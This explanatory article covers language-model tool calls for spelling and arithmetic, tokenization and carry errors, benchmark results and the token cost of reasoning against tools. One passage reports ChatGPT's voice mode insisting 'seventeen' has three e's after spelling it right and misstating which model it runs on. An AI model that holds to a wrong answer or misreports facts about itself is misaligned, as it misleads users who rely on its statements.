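# Spelling and calculation tools for language models: when they help and what they cost

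## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

In tool use, or function calling, a language model writes a request to run another program, then continues writing with that program's output added to its text. The program can do almost anything, such as search the web, query a database or send an email. Language models can write complex software and still miscount the letters in a word or get a three-digit multiplication wrong. A letter counter or a calculator avoids these mistakes and takes only a few lines of code to write. Whether such a tool improves the answers depends on how often the model would be wrong without it and on the drawbacks of the extra step.

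### Tokens, the context window and reasoning tokens

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, often a whole word or part of one, and adding it to the text so far. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the English average at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and notes that capitals and spaces can change the split, so "red" and "Red" may become different tokens. A model typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Predicting tokens takes fewer steps than predicting letters. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, count six tokens in "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which would take 25 predictions letter by letter. However, the model receives each token as a number and doesn't see the letters in it. *State Stream Transformer (SST)*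 (2025), a paper on a modified model design, gives the typical split of "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives the word as three numbers.

The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation, any documents and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and puts it at one million tokens for the company's recent models, or about 750,000 English words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Everything to do with tools also takes up space in the window, and Anthropic's *Manage tool context* warns that a long task with many tools can exhaust it. Accuracy also tends to fall as the window fills, so it is worth being selective about what goes in even when the window is large.

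Before they answer, many current models write reasoning tokens, which are working notes that the user usually does not see. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. A model can also reason between tool calls. For spelling and arithmetic, reasoning tokens are the main alternative to a tool, because a model can use them to write out a word letter by letter or multiply digit by digit.

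### One call, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant how many r's are in "strawberry". The question is famous because, as Barolo recounts, models until recently gave a confident wrong answer to it. Suppose also that the developer of this assistant has added a letter counter. Gradio, a Python library for building small web applications, has one in its documentation: a function that takes a word and a letter, converts both to lower case, and counts the matches. The function itself stays on the developer's machine. The model gets only a tool definition, which might look like this:

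```json
{
  "name": "letter_counter",
  "description": "Counts how often a letter occurs in a text. Ignores case.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "word":   {"type": "string", "description": "The text to search"},
      "letter": {"type": "string", "description": "One letter"}
    },
    "required": ["word", "letter"]
  }
}
```

The part under "input_schema" is the schema, which formally specifies the inputs, or parameters, that the tool accepts. The harness, the software around the model, sends the tool's definition along with the user's question. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that OpenAI's system then inserts the definition into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, in a syntax the model has been trained on. The model therefore receives the tool as more text in its context window, and this text uses tokens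 even when the user doesn't ask about letters.

When the model starts to write, it can either answer directly or call the tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude models by default call a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. A developer can change when the model calls a tool by adding a sentence of instruction, or can require a call by changing a setting. Under the default setting, the choice is made by the same token-by-token prediction that produces the rest of the reply, not by a separate program.

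If the model opts for the tool, it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of the tool and a value (an argument) for each parameter:

```json
{"name": "letter_counter", "input": {"word": "strawberry", "letter": "r"}}
```

The model then stops, before any counting has happened. The harness reads the call, runs the function with those two arguments and gets 3. It sends the model a second request containing the original question, the model's own call and the result, "3", with a label that ties the result to the call. With this in its context window, the model writes the final answer that there are three r's in "strawberry". If it had needed something else, it could have written another call instead, and the harness would have repeated these steps until the model produced an answer. Every call adds at least one such round trip, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* points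 out, and for a trivial question the round trip can take longer than the work itself.

The model does little of this itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published when the company first connected its chatbot to outside services, likewise explained that a language model by itself can only "emit text" and that another process has to act on that text. This is true even of built-in tools such as web search, which run on the provider's servers instead of the developer's.

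The letter counter works because of this division of labour. The model only has to copy the word into the call, which it can do in tokens. The function receives the word as an ordinary string of ten characters, which code can easily check one by one. But the model is given only the tool's definition and its output, not the function's code. In Gradio's example, the definition and the code differ in a small, harmless way, since the function is described as returning a message about how often the letter appears but returns only a number. If the mismatch were worse, odd-looking results would be the model's only evidence of it.

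### Where a call can go wrong

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to pass, and how to use the result. A model can get any of these decisions wrong.

The model first decides whether to call the tool. In a test from *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a model without tools spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly but then reported two r's. A model that has a letter counter can make the same mistake if it answers without using the counter. It can also call the tool for a question it would have got right on its own, which wastes a round trip.

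Choosing the tool hardly matters when the model has only one. If it also has a calculator and a web search, it can send a question about how to spell "strawberry" to the search engine and get back a blog post about strawberries.

Mistakes in the arguments are harder to notice, because the tool runs with whatever arguments it is given. One of the texts that Schick and colleagues processed mentions "85 patients (23%)". The model inserted a calculator call that divided 85 by 23 and got back 3.70, which is the correct quotient but irrelevant to the sentence. A model may also guess when information is missing. Anthropic warns that Claude might fill in New York when asked "What's the weather?" with no place given, and its Sonnet models are more likely to guess like this than its Opus models, which more often ask. In Gradio's letter counter example, the text boxes start out with "strawberry" and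 "r" in them, and Gradio uses those as default values when a model leaves an argument out. A call to count the r's in "blueberry" that omitted the word would therefore return 3 instead of 2.

In the last step, the model uses the result without further help from the tool. In another example from Schick and colleagues, 400 out of 1,400 participants pass a test, the calculator returns 0.29, and the model correctly converts this to "29%". No tool checks this conversion, though, and a model can also misread a correct result or repeat a wrong one.

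### A spelling tool, a calculator and a code interpreter

Developers who want exact spelling and arithmetic can choose from roughly three kinds of tool, which differ mostly in how much the model has to write.

| Tool | What the model supplies | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose spelling tool | word: "strawberry", letter: "r" | 3 |
| Calculator | expression: "347 * 286" | 99242 |
| Code interpreter | code: `print("strawberry".count("r"), 347 * 286)` | 3 99242 |

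A spelling tool that does only one job, such as counting a letter, leaves few ways to form a request badly. Some of these tools are mainly demonstrations. Glama's *Letter Counter MCP Server*, an entry in an online tool directory, describes its letter counter as a "joke/learning example".

Calculators are older than spelling tools and have had more serious use. They can be very simple. The one in *Toolformer* handled only the four basic operations and rounded every result to two decimal places.

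A code interpreter runs programs the model writes, usually in Python and inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. It can handle both spelling and calculation, as the table shows, and many other tasks. An assistant that already has one needs no further tool definitions to count letters or multiply.

That flexibility means the argument is now a whole program, which can be wrong. The interpreter doesn't check whether the program sets up the problem correctly, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes. For example, Python's count function is case-sensitive, so a program that counts "r" in "Strawberry Rhubarb" returns 4, when most people who asked would expect 5. Gradio's letter counter avoids this because its developer made it convert everything to lower case. A model using a code interpreter has to account for capitals each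 time it writes a program to count letters.

### From PAL to built-in tools

The code interpreter approach goes back to *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models. Models of the time did better on word problems when they wrote out their reasoning first, a technique called "chain of thought", but they often set up a problem correctly and then made arithmetic mistakes. In PAL, the model writes its reasoning as a Python program, and an interpreter computes the answer. For a question about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores the three numbers, multiplies the number of bagels by the price and subtracts the result from $23.

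On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 65.6% to 72.0% with the same underlying model, Codex. The gap was much larger when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy was then 61.2% with the interpreter and 23.1% with written reasoning alone. In 16 of 25 problems they compared, the written reasoning was nearly identical before and after the change, which suggests that arithmetic was the main weakness. The model did not decide whether to call the interpreter, however, because PAL sent it every question and used the program's output as the final answer.

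*Toolformer*, from February 2023, trained a model to decide for itself when to call a tool and which one to call. Researchers had attached calculators to language models before, but mostly with many human-written examples or for a task where they knew in advance which tool was necessary. Schick and colleagues started from GPT-J, a fairly small model, and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran all the calls and kept only those that helped the model predict the words that followed. Specifically, they kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following text when it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold they set for each tool. For a call that divided 85 patients by 23, the difference was −0.02, so any positive threshold would discard it. Further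 training on the remaining examples taught the model to write calls itself, as plain text like "Calculator(400 / 1400)", and generation then paused until the result came in.

The trained model scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% on three sets of arithmetic word problems. With tool calls switched off, it scored 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0%, and GPT-3, about 25 times its size, did little better. The model used the calculator on 97.9% of the problems. It would probably have used it less often if a call could begin only when the opening marker was the most likely next token, but the researchers let a call begin whenever the marker was among the ten most likely.

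Commercial products followed within weeks. In March 2023 OpenAI began to give ChatGPT users access to plugins, including a sandboxed Python interpreter and a connection to the computation service Wolfram. In June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that outside developers could describe their own functions to models trained to recognise when to call one and to write arguments that fit the schema. Today tools are a standard part of AI assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI both document the same basic loop, and Anthropic offers a code execution tool that a developer can switch on with a line in the request. Developers can also share tools across products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. For example, Gradio's letter counter works with Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor once the user pastes a few lines into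 the settings.

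## Why do capable models still make spelling and arithmetic mistakes?

A model that receives "strawberry" as three numbers, one per token, can spell the word only if it learned the spelling during training. Writing answers from left to right also makes arithmetic harder, because the model has to start with the digit that may depend on all the others. These two problems don't explain every mistake. Some models miscount items even when tokenization doesn't obscure them, and some seem to have the right count internally but still write a wrong one.

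The mistakes were still making the news in 2026. In late May, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer that appears with search results, told users that "Google" has two p's. TechRound lists other errors from the same system, which found one r in "poop" and spelled "journalism" as "j o u r n a d i s m". Google conceded in TechCrunch's *Why Google's AI can't spell Google (or anything else)* that counting within words was "a known challenge" and said it was working on this case. On June 3, Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, reported that AI Overview was still finding p's in "Google" and that ChatGPT had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week. (There are three.)

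*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's. The voice mode identified its underlying model as GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it was GPT-Live-1, an older model that can pass questions to a stronger one and had not done so. Anecdotes like this give no error rate, and the model that made the mistake may not be the company's best.

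### Spelling from memory

A model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. The embedding seems the natural place to store a token's spelling, since a token has the same letters wherever it appears. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) checked whether the spelling is there. They asked four models, each with roughly 7 billion weights (the values a model learns in training), to write out single tokens letter by letter. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens entirely correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9% correctly. All four models were above 94% on the first letter and did worse on each later one.

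The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a letter from the model's internal values. Given only the embedding, a probe could predict the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but accuracy fell with each later position in the word. Probes on later layers did much better. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy jumped a little before the halfway point of the layers. The model therefore seems to reconstruct most of a word's spelling across its layers, because the embedding doesn't contain all of it.

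This may explain why models that can spell a whole token often can't name the letter at a given position in it, an odd pattern in earlier research that Hiraoka and Inui set out to understand. Spelling in order is perhaps easier because the letters already written help the model find the next one. The model doesn't have that help when it directly answers a question about the fifth letter.

### Spelling tests on eight open-weight models

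The most detailed recent test comes from October 2026. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion weights. They include Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. In five of the six tasks, the model has to

- state the length of a string,
- say whether it contains a given letter,
- say whether it is a palindrome,
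- pick the longest of several strings, or
- work out the edit distance between two strings, meaning how many single-character changes turn one into the other.

These five tasks use English words and, for comparison, random strings of the same lengths. In the sixth task, the model must extract the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. Each model attempted the tasks with zero, one and four worked examples in the prompt.

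Tokens most clearly affected how accurately the models gave a word's length. Without reasoning or examples, the models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, and for 46.2% of those that took six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Errors were typically off by one. For example, Gemma4-31B gave "undeclared" 11 letters when it has 10. The word's tokens are "unde", "cl" and "ared".

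The one-token result is a little surprising, because a single token hides all of a word's letters. But one-token words such as "terminal" tend to be common, and a model can learn each one's length as a fact about the token. For "undeclared", it has to add up the lengths of three fragments. Words with many tokens also tend to be longer and rarer, so tokens may not account for the whole drop. The random strings help separate these explanations because they are as long as the English words but far less familiar. They were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference, while another 172 comparisons showed none. Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokens, since a random string averages 1.9 characters per token and an English word 3.2, so each token in a random string hides fewer characters.

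Larger models did better on the easy tasks. With four examples, Qwen3.5's accuracy at stating a length rose from 69.8% with 2 billion weights to 95.8% with 27 billion. Size helped much less on the hard tasks. GPT-OSS-20B scored 89.0% on edit distance, but no other model exceeded 43.0%. On extracting text by position, the best score with four examples was 6.75%, also from GPT-OSS-20B, and no other model scored above 0.5%. The English documents in that task averaged 2,128 characters, so a model had to track its position across hundreds of tokens of varying length. Larni and colleagues recommend leaving edit distance and extraction by position to ordinary code.

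Reasoning was not a dependable remedy. On palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy with reasoning went up when the prompt had no examples and down when it had some:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples and reasoning switched on, the model rejected every non-palindrome but also missed nearly a quarter of the real palindromes. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the four easier tasks. Larni and colleagues suspect that reasoning text interferes with tasks a model already does well, but they did not test this directly. Switching reasoning on also changes the prompt format and output length, so the comparison measures the setting's overall effect and can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The study also leaves out closed models and models with more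 than 32 billion weights, so its percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### How much of the problem is tokenization?

Hidden letters can't fully explain these mistakes. In Landymore's account, the voice mode spelled out "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n" correctly, with all four e's, and then said that there were three. Yank-Jacobs doubts the usual explanation because "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens should be thoroughly familiar. Familiarity doesn't reveal the letters in a token, but it gives a model many chances to learn them. The one-token results in *SyntaxBench* suggest that models learn at least the lengths of common words.

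*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), a larger study first posted in August 2025, compared the possible causes statistically. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, on questions built from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. The models had to reply with only a number. They averaged 77.3% on counting a given letter, and GPT-4o scored 89.5%. The study then measured how strongly various features of a question correlated with a correct answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred and only −0.05 for the number of tokens in the word. Counting the e's is therefore harder in a word with three than in a word with one, and the number of tokens matters little.

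Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter. The models averaged 43.6% at finding a letter's first occurrence and 32.4% at finding its last. For GPT-4o, the feature most strongly related to accuracy on both tasks was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. These results don't rule out tokenization as a cause of counting errors, because all seven models read tokens. The study compares different ways of splitting words but includes no model that reads individual letters. The results also don't contradict *SyntaxBench*, where the task most affected by tokens was stating a word's length, which depends on every letter in every token.

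One way around this limit is to ask models to count whole words, which doesn't require looking inside them. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 words. Accuracy on lists of common English words ranged from 30% to 86%. All seven models did better on lists of random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though these used about four times as many tokens per item. If extra tokens made counting harder, accuracy should have been lower on the random strings.

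The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-32B tended to replace an odd count with a nearby even one, and in one comparison it was right on every ten-item list but only 5% of eleven-item lists. Llama 3.1-70B almost always undercounted. A shared cause in the input would probably produce more similar errors. However, the random strings were both longer and more distinctive, which may have made them easier to keep apart. The result is also about whole words, so hidden letters could still cause spelling mistakes.

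When these models gave a wrong answer, a probe could still recover the true count from their internal values 85% to 96% of the time, against about 7% for a probe with shuffled labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) reported a similar result for counting letters. The study tested twelve versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion weights, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, yet probes could recover information about the count from the early and middle layers.

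A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it, so Datta and colleagues also intervened in the models. They ran a model on a question about the a's in "apple" and stored its internal values. Then they ran it on an altered question, for example with "ada" in place of "apple", and copied the stored values into one component at a time. A component was helping if the copy made the right answer for "apple" more likely, and hurting if it made that answer less likely. A few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer, in both the larger and smaller models. This is better evidence than a probe alone that a model can lose a count it had partly worked out. But all of these models were small and had to answer at once, with no reasoning tokens, so the strongest current models may fail for other reasons.

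Tests of newer models point to a weakness in counting itself. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, and measured the length beyond which each model was wrong more often than right. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The format of the text also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation and the format for 6%.

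Turning on reasoning did not change the median across the 77 models that allow both settings. Dai and Fan explain that taking notes helps little here, because a model that writes "37 so far" has no way to mark which of the identical items was the 37th. Few people need to count 300 identical letters, and "strawberry" is far shorter than any of these limits. But two models that only had to copy such a sequence into a tool call began to corrupt it after a few hundred items, so even a perfect counter could receive the wrong text.

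### Why carrying is difficult

Tokens also split numbers, sometimes in inconvenient places. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for two Claude models in September 2026 that are consistent with a rule of grouping digits in threes from the left. Under that rule, 12345 becomes "123" and "45", whereas a person would write 12,345. To add 678, the model has to line it up with 345, which straddles the two tokens. Qwen2.5 avoids this problem by giving every digit its own token.

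Writing the answer from left to right is a problem under either scheme. The sum 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4444 + 5556 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. A person with a pencil starts at the right and carries leftwards. A model that answers directly has to work out every carry internally before it writes the first digit. It can avoid this by working through the columns in reasoning tokens first, but that uses more tokens.

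Models' arithmetic errors often look like failed carries. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In small Qwen models, mistakes in the higher digits tended to be off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. Mistakes in the lower digits usually kept the right parity (odd or even), so an 8 might become a 6 but seldom a 7. Bolton and colleagues conclude that these models track a digit's parity more reliably than its value.

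In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on every product up to 99 × 99 to see how multiplication errors change with size. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, answered 34 × 29 with 1006 instead of 986, which has the right last digit but is 20 too high. Answers that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, made up 58% of the smallest model's mistakes and 90% of the largest model's. The smallest model was also more likely to be right on problems that appear often in a large collection of web text, but this link had almost disappeared in the largest.

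Sato concludes that small models mostly recall products, while larger ones carry out something like long multiplication and make errors in the same places people do. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the pattern of answers, not from inside the models. It does show that splitting numbers into single digits does not eliminate these errors, since Qwen2.5 already splits them this way and still makes mistakes.

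### The zero-error horizon

Sato's main proposal is a stricter way to score such tasks. The zero-error horizon is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes at all. If Tₙ is the set of all problems up to size n, and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly with a fixed prompt and no randomness in its output, then

ZEH = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}.

For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. A horizon of 20 means that the model gets every product up to 20 × 20 right and at least one product involving 21 wrong.

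In January 2026, Sato applied this to the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, which had to answer directly, without reasoning:

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | First failure | GPT-5.2's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10314 | 10414 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd or even?) | Length of string | 4 | 11000 | Odd | Even |
| Balanced parentheses | Length of string | 10 | A nested string of 11 characters | Balanced | Not balanced |
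| Graph colouring (fewest colours so that no linked points match) | Number of points | 4 | Five points with four links | 3 | 2 |

The multiplication error looks like a missed carry. On paper, 127 × 82 is 10160 + 254. The tens column gives 6 + 5 = 11, and forgetting to carry the 1 gives 10314, which is GPT-5.2's answer. The model may have reached it some other way. Reasoning didn't always help with the parentheses, either. On January 22, 2026, in ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons first, still often called the unbalanced string balanced.

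An average score would hide most of this. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. If 127 × 82 were its only error up to 127 × 127, it would score 99.99% on that range, and almost certainly 100% on a random sample. Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker model, made 141 errors on the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99, a score of 98.6%, but a random sample of 100 of those products would still have about a one-in-four chance of containing no errors. Its horizon is only 42. Qwen2.5-32B also scores 98.6%, with a horizon of 33.

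The choice of range can also mislead. Qwen2.5-7B looks about as good as the 72B model on products up to 20 × 20 or 50 × 50, but makes nearly five times as many errors on products up to 99 × 99. The horizon avoids this problem because the test continues until the model fails, so the tester doesn't pick the range.

The drawback is that a single mistake determines the result. A model with a horizon of 100 would drop to 9 if a slight change made it miss one product involving 10. The horizon also depends on how the question is worded. Qwen2.5-14B's ranged from 26 to 43 across five phrasings of the same request. Sato suggests using the lowest of several measurements where safety is at stake. The figure of 126 is therefore best read as a warning about GPT-5.2 under one prompt. It doesn't guarantee that the model will get 125 × 82 right in a long conversation, and it isn't an upper limit for the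 models OpenAI has released since.

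## What does it take for a model to do these tasks without a tool?

A model can do many short spelling and arithmetic tasks without a tool if it writes out the intermediate steps. Doing this for a word like "strawberry" takes a few dozen tokens, about as many as a call to a letter counter. Multiplying two long numbers this way can take thousands of tokens and still give the wrong answer. Researchers have also tried changing the model, with new ways of encoding numbers and spelling or with extra training on counting letters. Some of these changes work very well in small experiments, but most require training a new model.

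### Writing the work out

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model can write each letter with a running total:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

The last number is the answer. Without the running total, the model would still have to count the letters after spelling the word, the step ChatGPT's voice mode got wrong with "seventeen". Unlike a letter-counting tool, this method works only if the model can spell the word correctly.

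Long multiplication works in a similar way. For 347 × 286, the model multiplies 347 by each digit of 286 and adds the results:

- 347 × 6 = 2082
- 347 × 80 = 27760
- 347 × 200 = 69400
- 2082 + 27760 + 69400 = 99242

If 347 × 6 is too hard to do at once, the model can break it up further. It writes 7 × 6 = 42 and carries the 4, then 4 × 6 + 4 = 28 and carries the 2, then 3 × 6 + 2 = 20, which gives 2082. Each carry is in the context window before the model needs it, so the model no longer has to start with the leading digit, which depends on all the others. However, the work grows quickly, since multiplying two 3-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products and multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225.

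### How many tokens a calculation takes

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured this cost for eight leading models of 2025. They set nine tasks with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, used 500 problems per task, and told the models not to use tools. Comparing numbers was nearly solved. Most models could sort a short list or find its largest number more than 95% of the time, even without reasoning. Calculation was much harder, as the results for GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings show:

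| Task | Exactly right, minimal reasoning | Tokens | Exactly right, high reasoning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 21 | 46.8% | 28,086 |

Kreitner and colleagues describe addition as almost perfectly solved, based on a score that gives partial credit for correct leading digits. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gets 93.7 out of 100 on that score. But the models that used little or no reasoning got only 50% to 82% of the sums exactly right, which isn't accurate enough for adding up invoices.

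They estimate that one hard calculation typically takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Some models needed far fewer. GPT-OSS-120B got 87.2% of the multiplications right with an average of 1,820 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 13,698 tokens and got 27.8% right. The closed models may have used hidden tools, so their scores are upper bounds on what they can do without tools.

More reasoning can also lower accuracy on easy problems. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared Gemini 3 at its minimal and high thinking settings in August 2026 on a wide range of basic number tasks. The high setting used 21.3 times as many tokens per question (6,247 instead of 293). Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on unusually long numbers, but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on numbers of ordinary length, which Ni attributes to new errors made during the extra reasoning. The size of that fall is uncertain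 because some other scores in the survey look odd. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on one set of word problems and 85.5% on a version with an added clause, which should be harder. Problems with reading or grading the answers could explain this.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting, adding and dividing. Phi-4 scored 78.9% using an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long reasoning, scored 72.2% using an average of 6,066 tokens. On one division problem, Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 tokens and Phi-4 used 47, because Phi-4-reasoning checked its answer three times. The same kind of training raised the smaller Phi-4-mini's score from about 55% to 70%, but the trained version used 11 times as many tokens.

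Cutting the reasoning short to save money can make a model much less accurate. When Srivastava and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 35.2%. Its responses had averaged about 3,600 tokens without the limit, so the limit often cut them off before they reached an answer.

### Does a tool save tokens?

A tool should save tokens on a long calculation because the model no longer has to write the steps. On easy problems it may do the opposite. Srivastava and colleagues gave 12 models a calculator and two ways to run code. All 12 became more accurate, and all 12 used more tokens. Four of them show the range:

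| Model | Accuracy without tools | Tokens | Accuracy with tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 992 | 99.2% | 1,347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 268 | 97.9% | 567 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8% | 313 | 89.7% | 678 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 | 74.6% | 8,234 |

The numbers in these problems were between −1000 and 1000, so most steps were easy to write out. But some problems listed up to 64 numbers, and a model that used a tool had to copy the whole list into the call. Phi-4-reasoning also continued to write thousands of tokens around each call.

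Having a tool made less difference in *MatSciBench*, a set of college-level materials science questions from Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026). They asked five models that don't reason at length to write Python code for the calculations. Four models improved by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, GPT-4.1 stayed the same, and writing code added few tokens. One question asks for the minimum yield strength of a spring steel, given its stiffness and how much energy it must absorb. The calculation is just √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000) ≈ 926, so the hard part is knowing the formula. Zhang and colleagues also accepted answers within 5% of the correct value, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter.

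The best model with Python scored 70.2% on the questions without images. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 75.2% without Python but used far more tokens. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Still, reasoning can help a model choose a formula as well as evaluate it, while a calculator can only evaluate it.

### Changing the model

Kreitner and colleagues prefer to improve the model's own arithmetic. Their method, BitTokens, turns every number into a single token whose embedding contains the number's bits in the 64-bit format that most computers use for decimals. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so the format stores a plus sign, the exponent 2 (as 1025, because it adds 1023 to every exponent) and the binary digits of 0.625. To multiply two numbers in this form, the model can add the exponents and multiply the other factors, such as 1.625. An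 added output layer then predicts all the bits of the answer at once.

The models were small (117 million weights) and trained from scratch on 30 million examples of each task. The model with BitTokens got 97.8% of multiplication problems exactly right, compared with 78.4% for a model that read one digit per token and 29.0% for one with ordinary tokens. GPT-5 got the same score as BitTokens on a sample of the test, but it used thousands of tokens per problem, while the BitTokens model used about 8, including the question. On division, BitTokens scored 98.2%, and the best alternative scored 51.4%.

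BitTokens did badly on tasks with several steps. When the researchers trained a separate model for each task, models using BitTokens got about half of the leading digits right when calculating an average, while those using ordinary tokens or single digits got more than 96% right. A model that writes an answer digit by digit passes through all its layers again for each digit, so it has more chances to compute than a model using BitTokens, which has to finish the whole calculation in one pass.

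Spelling can also be added to the embeddings. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, combined each token's usual embedding with information about its first 16 bytes and their order (one byte is one letter in plain English text). This addresses Hiraoka and Inui's finding that a token's embedding contains only part of its spelling. It also saves the model from learning the same spelling repeatedly. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has 11 tokens for "apple", which differ in capitals, spaces and the like.

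In the largest models, with roughly 800 million weights, accuracy on counting a letter rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy on naming the letter at a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. The change also improved general language modelling by about as much as 8% more computing power would have. But easier access to the letters didn't teach the models to use them reliably. They still miscounted letters almost three times out of four, and neither version could reverse a single word (asked to reverse "wheat", they wrote "wheat").

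Developers can't simply enable either method in an existing model. A trained model's layers are fitted to its existing embeddings, and its output layer can only produce tokens from its existing vocabulary. BitTokens changes both for numbers, and Ni lists it among several promising fixes that require training from scratch. The spelling embeddings might be easier to add, since they don't change the vocabulary or the rest of the model, but Rabe and colleagues trained all their models from scratch and didn't test this.

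Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, does work on a finished model. In an early 2025 experiment, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 words labelled with their number of r's and tested it on another 7,790. Its error rate fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. The training carried over to some letters but not others:

| Model | Errors on "r" | Errors on "a" | Errors on "m" |
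|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on "r" | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

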